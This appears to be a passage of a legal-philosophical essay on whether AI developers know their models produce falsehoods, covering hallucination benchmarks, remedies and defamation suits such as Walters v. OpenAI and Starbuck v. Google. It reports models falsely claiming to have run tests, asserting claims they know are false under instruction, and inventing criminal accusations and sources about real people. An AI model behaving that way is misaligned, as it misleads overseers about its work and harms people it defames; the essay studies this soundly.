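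Fabrication rates look much lower when the questions resemble everyday use. OpenAI tested its GPT-5 models on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, and used another AI model with web access to grade the answers. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 1.1% of claims were wrong for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Because an answer usually contains several claims, the share of answers with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% respectively. Aigazine describes the improvement as 30 to 40 percent, but the share of answers with a major error fell by only about a fifth when GPT-5.2 is compared with GPT-5 rather than the less accurate GPT-5.1.

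On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports a hallucination rate of 49% for an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 52% for an October version. So OpenAI has published rates of 1.1%, 7.3% and 49% for models called GPT-5, depending on the version, the questions and whether it counted claims or answers. A marketer could quote any of these rates without saying anything false, which is a good reason to ask what was measured when someone makes a reliability claim.

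Later announcements mostly give relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer fabricated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. This could mean a fall from 2% to about 1% or from 40% to about 19%, a difference that matters a great deal to a lawyer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different kind of test, built from conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI put the same questions to Astra and measured whether it made any error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. OpenAI says that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that error rates on such hard cases are much higher than in normal use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Fortune that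 the card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026).

The flagged conversations also matter for premise 2 because they show that OpenAI knows more than an average rate of false answers. It keeps a collection of particular answers that users have reported as false, and it checks whether new models repeat them.

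Google has published less, at least in the past. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2025 card, criticizes Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro for describing many tests without giving the results.

Developers' figures suggest that fabrication in everyday use has fallen since 2025. They don't show by how much, because the companies keep changing their tests. Results on hard factual questions are more mixed, since some of the most knowledgeable models are also among the most likely to guess.

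### Steady rates and varying answers

Asking each question once can make a model look more reliable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, adapted from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

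A model's overall accuracy can still be quite steady. *CIVI* (2026) tests search agents, which are models that look things up before answering, on questions about civic information. In three runs on the same 410 questions, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points. A developer can therefore forecast its error rate well and still have little idea which answers will be wrong. (Whether that counts as knowing about the falsehoods is a legal question.)

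### When the model has the truth available

DeepSeek-V3 probably had no record of Kalai's birthday. But a model can also state something false when the truth is available to it, either from its training or from the record of what it has just done. Taylor and Bergen measured this in 2025 with their two-player games.

Developers now run their own tests for fabrication. One test, MASK, checks whether a model will contradict its stated belief when a user or a deployer's instructions push it to. CCStartup's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports a figure for Opus 4.7 that appears to be its MASK score. Anthropic later found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false if it judged the harm to be low. In those cases, the person who wrote the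 instruction can be held responsible for the falsehood.

Users put gentler pressure on a model when their questions assume something false. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview corrected the false assumption 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in earlier system cards.

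Models also give false reports of their own work, for example by saying that they ran a test when they didn't. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions its products normally include to discourage such behaviour, so the rates for ordinary users may be lower.

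We should be careful about inferring a model's beliefs from these tests. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Asked later which number it chose, the model might answer 7. But if the model is in the same state in every run until that question, and its answers then vary, it can't have chosen a number beforehand. Similarly, a MASK result shows that a model makes different statements with and without pressure, which is weaker than showing that it hides a settled belief. False reports of work are easier to establish, because the developer can compare the report with a log of what the model did.

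### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is abstention: training or instructing a model to decline when it is unsure. The invented company could decline all 10,000 of its daily questions on obscure law. That would prevent 6,000 fabrications a day, or 30% of the total, but lawyers would also lose 4,000 answers without fake cases. The other 14,000 fabrications would remain.

Real models show the same tradeoff on a larger scale. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview got only 12.1% of answers wrong on a multilingual test of facts but replied "unsure" 55.2% of the time. A user who wants a research assistant may not accept one that declines more than half the questions.

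Abstention withholds fewer correct answers if doubtful ones can be identified. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that signals inside a model help to predict whether its answers are accurate. Inconsistent answers are another clue, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. A developer can therefore ask the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies conflict. But asking five times costs roughly five times as much, and this check misses any mistake the model repeats every time.

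Retrieval gives the model documents to work from, which makes it less likely to guess, and gives the user something to check. But models with retrieval still make many errors. On a set of 150 *CIVI* questions, people answered 93% correctly, compared with 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the test shows that a search tool alone doesn't make a model as reliable as a person.

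Some of the remaining errors aren't fabrications. In December 2024 Google's AI Overview described a nonexistent sequel to the film *Encanto* as real because it had drawn on a website where fans post ideas for imaginary films. Willison considers this a fault in Google's system as a whole, since the model had summarised the page it was given. He also points out that users can catch many errors by checking a report's references, but can't easily notice when the search has missed something important.

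Developers can also train a model to be more accurate or more cautious. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu* gives results on a medical test for Baichuan-M3 with and without "fact-aware" reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards some answers over others. With this training, the share of the model's claims refuted on the test fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of uncertain claims fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. Wizwand doesn't report what the training cost or whether it made the model less useful in other ways.

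Training can also damage a model's calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers quite closely matched how often it was right, and afterwards they matched less well. OpenAI therefore had evidence in 2023 that the base model's probabilities were a useful guide to its uncertainty and that later training had made them less reliable.

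A developer that has such information could show it to users. A note that an answer is probably wrong takes almost no computing power and, unlike a refusal, lets the user see the answer. But people may find constant warnings annoying or stop reading them. Warnings are also only as reliable as the model's calibration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's evaluators found its latest model, Mythos 5.2, "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a test on biology research. A confidence label from that model on the originality of an idea might mislead people further.

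Finally, the developer can check answers before they go out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for input and $40 per million for output. If the invented company used this model to read 5,000 tokens of the cited case and write a 200-token verdict, each check would cost 4.8 cents. Checking one citation in every answer would cost $48,000 a day, but checking only the 10,000 answers on obscure law would cost $480. Users would also wait longer, though the company could reduce the delay by paying double for a mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as fast.

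### What is cheap to fix

The easiest fabrications to catch are those that a program can compare with a reliable list. For example, a program can look up a court case in a good legal database without using a language model. If the company has such a database, it could check the citations in all 1,000,000 answers and remove the ones it can't find. It would lose some real cases that the database lacks, probably more of them in obscure areas of law. Still, the company would find it hard to argue that 20,000 fake cases a day are an unavoidable result of using a language model.

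False reports of work are similar, because the developer can check them against its own logs, which record whether the model ran the test or the search. Even this check takes some engineering.

A developer that knows about a particular falsehood can also suppress it, although the methods may be crude. In 2024, ChatGPT would stop with an error message rather than write certain names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. A block like this prevents true statements as well as false ones and affects everyone who shares the name. Willison notes that OpenAI's block applied only to its consumer apps, not to the version that deployers use to build their own services.

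Preventing a model from guessing when it has low confidence takes little computation, but the model then answers fewer questions, and the developer may lose customers. How much users lose depends on what they need. Someone who wants ideas for a novel loses a lot if the model keeps declining, while a lawyer preparing a court filing may prefer that it decline.

Falsehoods are hard to catch when the model states them consistently and confidently and no list can expose them. A fact that appears once in the training text may not appear in any database. A citation can also name a real case but misstate what the court decided. To catch that, a checker has to read the case and understand the argument, and a model doing the checking can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. Even if the invented company removed every fake case, its lawyers would still have to read the real ones.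 Anthropic's evaluators saw a related fault in Mythos 5.2, which cited literature that was only superficially relevant.

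## Knowing a rate and knowing a falsehood

The invented company's testers can predict roughly how many of the assistant's answers will contain a fake case, but not which ones. If each answer is independent of the others, a day's million answers are virtually certain to include some with fake cases, and on nearly every day the number will fall between 19,700 and 20,300. But if the testers are asked about a single answer picked at random, they should say it probably doesn't contain a fake case, and they will be right 98% of the time.

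Their confidence depends on which answers, and how many, we ask about.

| Answers | Chance that at least one contains a fake case |
|---|---|
| One answer, not on obscure law | 1.4% |
| One answer, subject unknown | 2% |
| One answer on obscure law | 60% |
| Five answers on obscure law | 99% |
| 228 answers, subjects unknown | 99% |
| A day's million answers | Practically 100% |

How plausible premise 3 is depends a great deal on which row of the table we use.

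### Practical certainty and scale

Under the Model Penal Code, people knowingly cause a result if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. The roofer above the street market meets this test without knowing which shopper the tile will hit. So the company can't defend itself just by saying it doesn't know which lawyers it will mislead.

Deciding what counts as the conduct is harder. Suppose a second roofer works above quiet streets and looks down before every throw, but each tile still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting somebody. Over a career of 100,000 tiles, this roofer is practically certain to hurt someone and will hurt about ten people on average. Most of us would say that the roofer took a small risk many times, but if the conduct is the whole career, the roofer injured those people knowingly.

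The law professor Kenneth Simons analysed cases like this in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). He distinguishes individualized knowledge, such as knowing that this act will hurt this person, from statistical knowledge, such as a builder's knowledge that a large enough project will probably kill a worker. He defends the law's usual practice of treating statistical knowledge as much less culpable. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a later edition of the American Law Institute's summary, similarly recommends limiting the "substantial certainty" test for intentional injury to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of potential victims in a localized area.

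One reason to agree with Simons is that statistical certainty depends on a business's size as well as its conduct. A careful rival that answered a million questions a day with a fabrication rate of 0.01% would still be practically certain to produce fake cases tomorrow, about 100 of them. A careless start-up that answered one question a day with a 60% rate would not be practically certain to produce any. A test based on each product's total output would therefore treat the careful company as the worse offender. It would also catch every large newspaper, since editors know they will print some errors this year.

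Scale matters in other ways. The bigger company misleads more people and can spread the cost of a citation checker over more customers. These are reasons to expect it to take more precautions, but not to think it knows that any particular answer is false.

It would be too lenient to ask instead what the developer knew about each individual answer. Nobody at the company reads an answer before it goes out, so the company would never know that an answer was false, even if its assistant had cited the same fake case every day for a year.

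This leaves classes of answers, which are more promising but need some limits. We could define a class as "answers that contain a fake case" and truthfully say that the company knows they are all false, but this would be useless, because the company can't tell which answers belong to the class. The class should be one that the developer can recognise before the answer goes out, from the question, the draft answer or the person it names. The developer should also have learned how often answers in that class are false. (A developer that avoids finding out raises a separate problem, which the law handles under willful blindness.)

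Answers on obscure law meet both conditions. The company isn't practically certain that a particular answer is false, since 40% contain no fake case. But a lawyer who asks five such questions has a 99% chance of getting at least one fake case. If the company can see that a subscriber asks about obscure law every day, it can be practically certain of giving that subscriber a fake case within the week. That is close to individualized knowledge, because it concerns an identifiable person and a short period.

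### Actual malice

Courts have mostly faced this problem in defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage someone's reputation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice doesn't require spite. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Supreme Court later extended the actual malice rule to public figures.

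The Court has described the reckless kind of actual malice as serious doubt about a statement's truth, or a high degree of awareness that it is probably false. A 2% chance that a case is fake falls far short of either. A 60% chance makes falsehood probable, though a court might still require a higher probability.

Private people usually have to prove only negligence. Neither standard requires an intent to make anyone believe the falsehood, so a defamation case can show what a developer knew about a false output without showing that the developer intended to deceive.

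### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes what happened. Riehl pasted in parts of the legal complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or retrieve documents, but after two more attempts it produced a summary anyway. The summary said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money, an accusation ChatGPT had made up.

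Riehl was unusually well placed to notice the error. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that he sat on the foundation's board and that Walters was one of its spokespeople. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. When he asked it for news reports about the case, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit began. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

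Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, meaning she found nothing for a jury to decide. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no damages to recover.

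Cason thought a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts, because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it couldn't open the document. Riehl himself hadn't believed the accusation. This argument would be weaker if the reader had known nothing about the foundation and had taken the answer at face value.

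Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. ABA Journal reports that he couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction. So Walters had given OpenAI no notice of the falsehood.

Fault is the ground that matters most for premise 3. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would fabricate. Cason replied that no case makes a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Such a rule would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every harmful error however much care it took. This reply seems right, because a maker can know that its product will sometimes fail without being careless. For much the same reason, we shouldn't say the careful roofer injured people knowingly.

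A plaintiff could still prove negligence by showing what a careful developer would have done differently. Walters offered no such evidence and didn't rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors. A plaintiff with their own expert could therefore get a different result. According to Goldman's blog, relying on industry practice has another weakness, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard by which a court would judge it.

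Cason also classed Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice. In her view, Walters hadn't shown that any of the company's staff could have told in advance that Riehl's summary "would probably be false". AEI explains that, under the ruling, knowing ChatGPT might make a mistake is different from knowing that a specific output is probably false.

The result of that test depends on how we describe the output. If we describe it only as an answer from ChatGPT, it was unlikely to be false. But it was also a summary of a document that ChatGPT had just said it couldn't open, and summaries like that are very likely to contain made-up claims. Walters might have argued that OpenAI knew about this kind of error and could have made ChatGPT refuse to write such summaries. He would have needed evidence that somebody at OpenAI knew, and he offered none.

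Cason also wrote that the warnings "negate any possibility" that a jury could find actual malice, in a passage that *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT’s Invented Allegations* quotes from Reuters. Walters had already objected to this reasoning. In his brief, as reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who passes on a rumour after admitting that it may not be true. The objection has some force. A warning is evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to pass off every answer as reliable and that it knew some answers would be wrong, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew about any particular answer.

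In a brief filed in the case, a legal clinic at New York University rejected both extreme positions. If developers were liable only when they knew about each output in real time, people would have no remedy even when a company knew its tool kept repeating the same false accusation about them. But developers could hardly release these tools at all if a general awareness of fabrication were enough to make them liable. In the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, the clinic looks to other areas of law for a rule in between.

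### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, says he repeatedly warned Google. A Delaware court has let his case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, go forward. The ruling, Adams (2026), details his allegations, which Judge Adams had to assume were true at this stage.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging Google, its chief executive and a senior scientist, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day and they corresponded by email. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

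Starbuck sent written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and they reached Google's legal department. His lawsuit concerns 22 later outputs from Google's AI, the first five from 14 August and the last from 17 October. About half contain invented accusations of sexual misconduct. Others attribute to him a criminal record, restraining orders, a shooting, a false claim of military service or an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Four place him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that the AI also made up sources for its claims. Google didn't argue that any of the 22 outputs was true.

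Google responded publicly that the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That doesn't fit the 22 outputs well, since all date from 2025.

Google moved to dismiss, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the outputs, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he had suffered damages. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments and denied the motion.

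Google relied heavily on its disclaimers, arguing that they prevented a reasonable person from believing the outputs and ruled out malice. Adams declined to consider their effect yet, because the complaint didn't describe them and she had no evidence of their wording or prominence, or of whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them. She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, including unrebutted expert testimony. Delaware law also doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement, so a sceptical reader like Riehl might not have defeated the claim there.

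The notices were more important to the ruling on malice. Google objected that the complaint didn't reveal their contents, and Adams acknowledged that the court didn't know which false statements, if any, they identified. But she thought it possible that they identified the same 22 claims, that they reached the people responsible for policing the AI's outputs, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice in the responsible individuals, not just in Google as an organisation. Since the notices came before all 22 outputs, they could have identified these claims only if the AI had also made them earlier.

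Adams was applying Delaware's standard for a motion to dismiss, under which a plaintiff only has to show that success is possible, not probable. The ruling therefore establishes very little about what Google knew. It also doesn't decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that it could. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss, in January 2024, but lost 16 months later.

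Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's own statements, including an alleged admission of bias against him. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams thought it premature to rule this theory out. When Starbuck filed the case, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's group blog, had called such statements a red herring but took the notices seriously. If Starbuck could prove that Google kept publishing the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them, that might be enough for actual malice.

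### Wolf River Electric and private plaintiffs

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar contractor with about 200 employees, may not have to prove actual malice. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued Wolf River. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* quotes one version of the false claim, that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit" over its solar panel sales.

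Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Unlike Walters, it claims specific losses. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract that month, even though Wolf River's chief executive had told the customer the claims were false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of economic loss.

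Google tried to move the case to federal court but applied too late. It received a letter about the $24.7 million on 14 March 2025 and had 30 days from then to file, but it filed on 9 June. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court. The order settled only which court would hear the case, not whether Google was at fault.

If negligence is the standard, Wolf River won't have to show that anyone at Google knew or suspected that the statement was false. It will still have to show what a careful company would have done, which Walters failed to do. According to the complaint, Google's AI Overview linked to several sources for its accusation, and none of them contained it. An expert could testify about how hard it would have been to compare the accusation with the linked pages before publishing it. This argument doesn't depend on notice to Google, which helps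 Wolf River because it was already losing customers in 2024, and a warning sent after it discovered the problem would have come too late to save those contracts.

### What notice changes

Notice is a warning to the developer that its model is producing a particular falsehood or kind of falsehood. It gives the developer better information than an average rate. Suppose a lawyer writes to the invented company to say that its assistant keeps citing *Harlow v. Pike*, a case that doesn't exist, and the company confirms this. Most of the assistant's answers are free of fake cases, but the company now knows that any answer relying on *Harlow v. Pike* contains one. If it does nothing and the assistant cites the case again, it can no longer say that it knew only a rate.

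The warning also makes a general disclaimer less adequate. "AI can make mistakes" may fairly describe what a developer knows about a random answer. But after the lawyer's letter, the company knows something much more specific about *Harlow v. Pike*, which the disclaimer omits.

But a developer that receives a complaint doesn't yet know whether the complaint is true. People also complain about accurate statements, especially embarrassing ones, and American courts have long held that a newspaper doesn't have to accept a denial from the person it writes about. A newspaper normally has a source to weigh against the denial, though. If a developer investigates and finds that its model made up the source, the developer has no reason left to believe the accusation in the output. A developer should therefore have time to check a complaint before we say that it knows the output is false.

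Notice matters less in some legal systems. In Germany, two publishers sued after Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked them to fraud. Google relied on a rule that, according to UTS (2026), protects search platforms that list other people's content unless they fail to act after being notified of an obvious violation. The publishers had given Google formal notice on 2 February 2026, 13 days after they first documented the falsehoods. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction in May and found Google directly liable for the text, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. However, the injunction was an order to stop, not a finding that Google had lied.

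Notice of one specific false sentence gives the developer the clearest knowledge, but it may not prevent much. Unlike a newspaper, which can delete a false sentence from its archive, a language model writes a new answer each time and may produce a different falsehood about the same person. If Google had blocked the claim that Starbuck joined the Capitol riot as soon as that claim appeared in one of the 22 outputs, it would have prevented only three of the other 21.

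*Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, follows a similar pattern. James Keene, an author and self-described former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. He complained twice that month and again after late June, and says Google apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. In September 2026 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his new complaint, filed in October, which alleges that an AI Overview repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026 and that others later called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

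If Keene can prove that Google's AI repeated the life-sentence claim, the repetition is strong evidence, because he had told Google a year earlier that the claim was false. The later statements are harder to use because Google couldn't have learned from his first complaints that its AI would invent a career in gun dealing. It could have learned that the AI's answers about him were unreliable, so the value of those complaints depends on whether notice about one person is enough. Keene, like Starbuck, has to prove actual malice. Google has argued in his case that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, as Law360's *Google* (2026) reports, but the judge found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared.

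Notice about a person identifies the victim, unlike an average rate of falsehood, but it doesn't give the developer the rate for that person. Starbuck listed 22 false outputs, but we don't know how many answers Google's AI gave about him in those weeks. If it gave 50, Google had good reason to expect that the next might well be false. If it gave 50,000 and the rest were accurate, the next was very probably true. We also don't know who asked the questions, and Adams noted that it remained to be shown whether anyone besides Starbuck had received these outputs. A developer could measure the rate for a person by asking its model about them a few hundred times and checking the answers. That seems a modest thing to expect once it has received a credible complaint that its model is inventing crimes.

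A warning about a kind of error covers more answers than a warning about one falsehood, but some kinds are too broad to be useful. Walters relied on the warning that "the model fabricates," and Cason was right to find it insufficient. A narrower description can be more useful. Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River all allege that Google's AI attributed an accusation to sources that didn't support it or didn't exist. Google could look for this kind of error before publishing an answer by checking whether the source exists and contains the accusation. An accusation that fails the check may still be true, but Google would have no apparent basis for it.

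So notice must identify a group of answers that the developer can recognise in advance, and give it good reason to think they are probably false, but it doesn't have to identify the exact sentence. The warning can also come from inside the company. The invented company's testers already know that 60% of answers on obscure law contain a fake case, and they can recognise the questions. A lawyer's letter of complaint would add little beyond a name and an example. The company's best remaining defence is that the people who approved the assistant and wrote its slogan had never seen the testers' figures.

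## Collective knowledge

The invented company's defence depends on how it divides its work. The testers know how often the assistant cites fake cases on obscure law, the marketers wrote the slogan, and neither team has seen the other's work. According to premise 4, the company still has a culpable state of mind. The natural way to defend this premise is to appeal to the doctrine of collective knowledge, which would pool what the two teams know.

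### United States v. Bank of New England

In the doctrine's best-known case, a bank failed to file the reports that American law requires for cash transactions of more than $10,000. In the 1980s, a bank had fifteen days to file each report, and it committed a felony if it willfully failed to file as part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year.

On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough handed a teller at the same branch of the Bank of New England two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after a grand jury had sent it a subpoena. A trial jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England* (Bownes, 1987).

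The bank could break the reporting rule willfully only if it knew about the rule. The trial judge told the jury that it could find this knowledge in a single employee or in all the employees together. If Employee A knew one facet of the rule, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. Bownes replied that companies divide their operations, and the knowledge that goes with them, into small components, and that a company knows the sum of what its components know. He thought the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" for a company organised in this way.

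This reasoning has some appeal. Companies divide up work because it is efficient, and it would be strange if doing so also meant that the law treated them as knowing less than a sole trader with the same files.

But pooling probably contributed little to the result. According to Bownes's opinion, McDonough gave all the cheques to one teller, who handed over all the cash. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis 2016) and *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* instead describe several tellers who each handled part of a withdrawal, so that nobody saw the total. The instruction was about pooling knowledge of the rule, and several employees already knew the rule well. A memo sent to every branch manager and head teller in May 1983 required them to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. An auditor had also discussed the point with the branch's two head tellers. A former teller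 testified that one of them, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer".

Covington infers from this testimony that the appeals court relied on Murphy's own willfulness, which *respondeat superior* attributes to the bank. Murphy's willfulness can explain only part of the verdict, because the testimony concerned one occasion out of 31 and the jury had acquitted Murphy of helping the bank break the law.

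The trial judge had also allowed the jury to convict if the bank's failure to file resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. Bownes thought the jury could find flagrant indifference in the employees' failure even to ask whether the withdrawals had to be reported. So this ground for conviction also depended on more than adding up innocent facts, because the employees had ignored their own suspicions.

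### Collective intent

Diamantis explains why collective intent, a guilty purpose that no single employee had, is harder to accept than collective knowledge. People can know only what is true, so one employee's knowledge can't contradict another's, and we can add it together. But beliefs and intentions can conflict. If a teller intends to skip a report and the supervisor intends every report to be filed, the doctrine provides no way to decide what the bank intended.

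The invented company has the same difficulty. If we pool what its employees think, it knows about the 60% rate through its testers but also believes, through its marketers, that its citations are trustworthy. That belief matters because the tramway directors in *Derry v Peek* escaped liability through honest belief, and such a belief can also rule out knowledge under the Model Penal Code. A court therefore has to decide whose belief counts as the company's, and pooling more knowledge won't settle that question.

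Degrees of carelessness are hard to add up as well. Diamantis recounts the prosecution of a British company whose ferry set sail with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The company was careless at every level, but the court acquitted it of manslaughter because no single employee had been grossly negligent. Cases like this are a good reason to judge a company as a whole, but they don't show that adding up its employees' states of mind is the right way to do it.

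According to Covington, Massachusetts courts explicitly let prosecutors use collective knowledge for crimes that require only knowledge, but not for crimes that require intent or recklessness. Some older federal cases seem to go further. Courts in those cases found that trucking companies had willfully broken safety rules when employees collectively knew of violations and the companies did nothing. Covington notes that the law there imposed a specific duty on the company, "willfully" could mean mere indifference to that duty, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard. *Bank of New England* fits this pattern fairly well. The invented company's slogan doesn't, because it breaks no filing rule and someone suing over it for fraud would have to prove a more demanding state of mind.

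*United States v. Pacific Gas and Electric* is perhaps the closest a court has come to accepting collective intent. Prosecutors wanted to charge PG&E, a California utility, with willfully violating the Pipeline Safety Act. They told the grand jury, which decides whether to bring charges, that it could rely on the actions of all the company's employees rather than those of any one person. PG&E asked the court to dismiss the charges, arguing that no court had ever combined intent across employees.

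In December 2015, the court refused to dismiss the charges. It held that a grand jury could consider whether employees who knew of a duty and disregarded it had together shown that the company was willful. It added that the prosecutor had not asked the grand jury to combine innocent pieces of information. PG&E also had to meet a difficult standard at this stage, because a court can dismiss charges over an error in the grand jury proceedings only if the error prejudiced the defendant.

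In July 2016 the same court gave the trial jury a stricter instruction, under which it could find that PG&E had acted willfully only if a particular employee had. Covington doubts one commentator's claim that the case was the first in decades to hold a company liable on a theory of collective intent, and the final instruction supports that doubt.

### Innocent pieces of knowledge

Some judges won't pool employees' knowledge even when the law requires no intent to defraud. Science Applications International, a government contractor, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials and promised to disclose conflicts of interest. It also had relationships with companies involved in this recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. The trial judge told the jury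 to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found against the company, which faced about $6.5 million in tripled damages and penalties.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2010), threw out that part of the judgment. Under the False Claims Act, a company acts knowingly if it has actual knowledge, deliberately ignores the truth or recklessly disregards it. The court objected that the pool made it too easy to hold a company liable. The jury could have found that the company knowingly submitted false claims even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. A company could then owe triple damages for a failure of communication. Borrowing a phrase from another appeals court, the judges refused to let plaintiffs prove knowledge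 from "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". They thought the rules on deliberate ignorance and recklessness were enough to deal with companies that keep information in separate compartments.

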